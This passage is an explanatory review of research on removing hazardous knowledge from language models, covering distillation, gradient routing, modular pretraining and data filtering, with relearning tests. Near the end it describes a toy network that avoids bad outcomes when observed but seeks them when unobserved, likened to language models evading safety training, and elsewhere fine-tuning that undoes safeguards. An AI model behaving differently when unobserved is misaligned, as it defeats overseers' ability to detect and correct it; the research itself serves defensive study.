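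Developers can use a fresh network even without an oracle to copy. They can suppress the knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then train a new network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. This training is known as distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. The new network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs, so the hidden knowledge is not passed on. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required them to label all of it.

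The distilled models relearned far more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. How well distillation worked depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU solved 62 per cent of the permitted problems and 6.8 per cent of the forbidden ones. A model unlearned with a method that pushes it towards uniform guessing on forbidden problems solved 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent, and the model distilled from it was harder to retrain.

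The main cost is training a whole network again. To reduce it, the researchers damaged the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 the result is a randomly initialised network. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of filtering the data and retraining, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

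The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model. The method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 per cent, and rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015 per cent of its original pretraining data.

### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

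Removing knowledge of a subject would be simpler if the network kept it in one place. Ordinary training doesn't do this, but *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can. Developers choose which weights each piece of training text may change. They direct the updates from text about the restricted subject to a small reserved set of weights, then delete those weights after training.

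Routing and filtering both need labels for the unwanted text, but routing can work better when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did. Their explanation is that the reserved area becomes good at predicting forest stories early in training. It then helps predict the unlabelled ones too, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn, an effect they call absorption.

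But it also made the model worse at other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most durable method, and routing did no better than RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Text labelled as restricted changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head in 32, plus a small group of neurons in each layer, for biology.

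After deleting the reserved weights, they ran a relearning test. The table shows how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 13 |
| Never trained on biology articles | 85 |
| Never trained on biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 |
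| Trained on everything with routing, then reserved weights deleted | 92 |

The routed model had trained on every biology article, yet it needed about as much text to relearn the subject as models that had never seen one, so by the relearning standard the knowledge had been removed. Deleting the weights also made the model slightly worse at other subjects, a loss equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 per cent of the computation used in training. This may have slowed its relearning a little, but not enough to explain a sevenfold difference from RMU.

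Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaks out of the reserved area. In a bilingual model, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in that comparison had just 64 million parameters.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio, a software company, did the work with Anthropic and published it in July. The aim is to offer different users different versions of one model. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, the same knowledge of cybersecurity can help people patch a vulnerability or exploit it. Similarly, a vetted laboratory might get a version with advanced virology, while everyone else gets one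 without it.

For each restricted subject, the method adds a small module of neurons to every layer. Training on text about a subject mainly updates that subject's modules, and deleting them removes the model's knowledge of it. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four restricted subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as never training on the subjects, and the removal lasted when they retrained the model on the deleted material. A standard unlearning method lost almost all its effect in the same test.

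Modular pretraining produced all five versions in the comparison with one training run, while filtering would have taken five. The four modules can be combined in 16 ways. A simpler approach worked about as well in the main tests. It trains a model on filtered data, then adds each restricted subject through a separate LoRA adapter that developers can leave out. Modular pretraining did better when several subjects were active together and when half the data had no labels.

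The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers deleted a subject, larger models fell further behind a model trained on everything, measured by the amount of training needed to reach the same level. But they were still better at that subject in absolute terms than smaller models, presumably because general knowledge helps. Nobody has yet worked out how to teach a modular model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

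### Never learning it

The most direct approach is to keep the material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology. Their strongest filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the suspect documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

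They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models were substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps at most. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the hazardous material.

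The protection is not absolute, since the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and an attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset and test questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

The researchers also tried an additive approach. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents to contain false information, then trained on the rewritten versions. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to improve their guesses.

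Filtering also discards a lot of useful text. Shilov and colleagues report that only 44 per cent of what one of these biology filters flagged was actually hazardous. Filters can also miss hazardous text, which is expensive to correct. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on how to limit what models can do, that developers who find an unwanted ability after training would have to filter the data again and retrain.

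### Looking it up or working it out

A model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a passage with the answer. This limitation can be useful to a company that runs its own model, because it could give trusted users access to a restricted database without training the model on its contents.

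Models can also infer what developers left out. If a model knows that Anna is Ben's mother and that Clara is Ben's full sister, it can work out that Anna is Clara's mother, even if it has forgotten that fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied family relationships like these and found that removing a single fact could require a model to forget more than ten others. None of the four methods it tested could remove at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts while keeping accuracy on other facts at 80 per cent or more.

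The same difficulty arises with hazardous knowledge, much of which follows from ordinary science. Siddiqui and colleagues say one of the main obstacles to filtering is that a model can derive harmful information from harmless data. Better reasoning makes this worse, because the model needs fewer facts to fill a gap. Developers could remove more of the surrounding science, but the model would then be less useful to people who need that science for legitimate work.

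### Tendencies have no obvious dataset

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. A tendency such as flattery or hostility has no such source. Two other research groups filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request, and that it may need some understanding of bad conduct to avoid it. This is speculation, but it fits the results of filtering out text about misbehaving AI, which helped much less than adding examples of good behaviour.

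Isolation may be more useful, because it can use the cases where developers see a model misbehave. Cloud and colleagues tested it in a simple game where a small network moved around a grid and could end on a diamond, which they wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. They could check which square it had reached in only some of the games, and the network's input included whether a square was under observation. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the network to avoid ghosts when observed and to go to nearby ghosts when unobserved. Language models show the same kind of displacement when their safety training misses a trigger.

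With gradient routing, the researchers sent what the network learned from observed diamonds and observed ghosts to separate modules, then used only the diamond module. The network went for diamonds even on unobserved squares. With 5 per cent of squares observed, it did about as well as other methods did with six times as much observation. So, at least in a toy setting, developers can separate a tendency from the rest of a network and remove it. The approach works only if the remaining module behaves sensibly on its own, which it won't always do, and if developers anticipate the fault before training.

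The evidence is strong enough to conclude that training can sometimes remove knowledge from a model. The Wikipedia model learned biology, lost it, and then needed about as much text to relearn it as a model that had never been trained on it. But this worked because its developers had planned the removal before training began. Distillation doesn't require this planning, but it rebuilds much or all of the network. When developers fine-tune an ordinary finished model, it usually keeps what it learned in pretraining, whether they penalise right answers, teach wrong ones or train it to copy a model that never learned the material.
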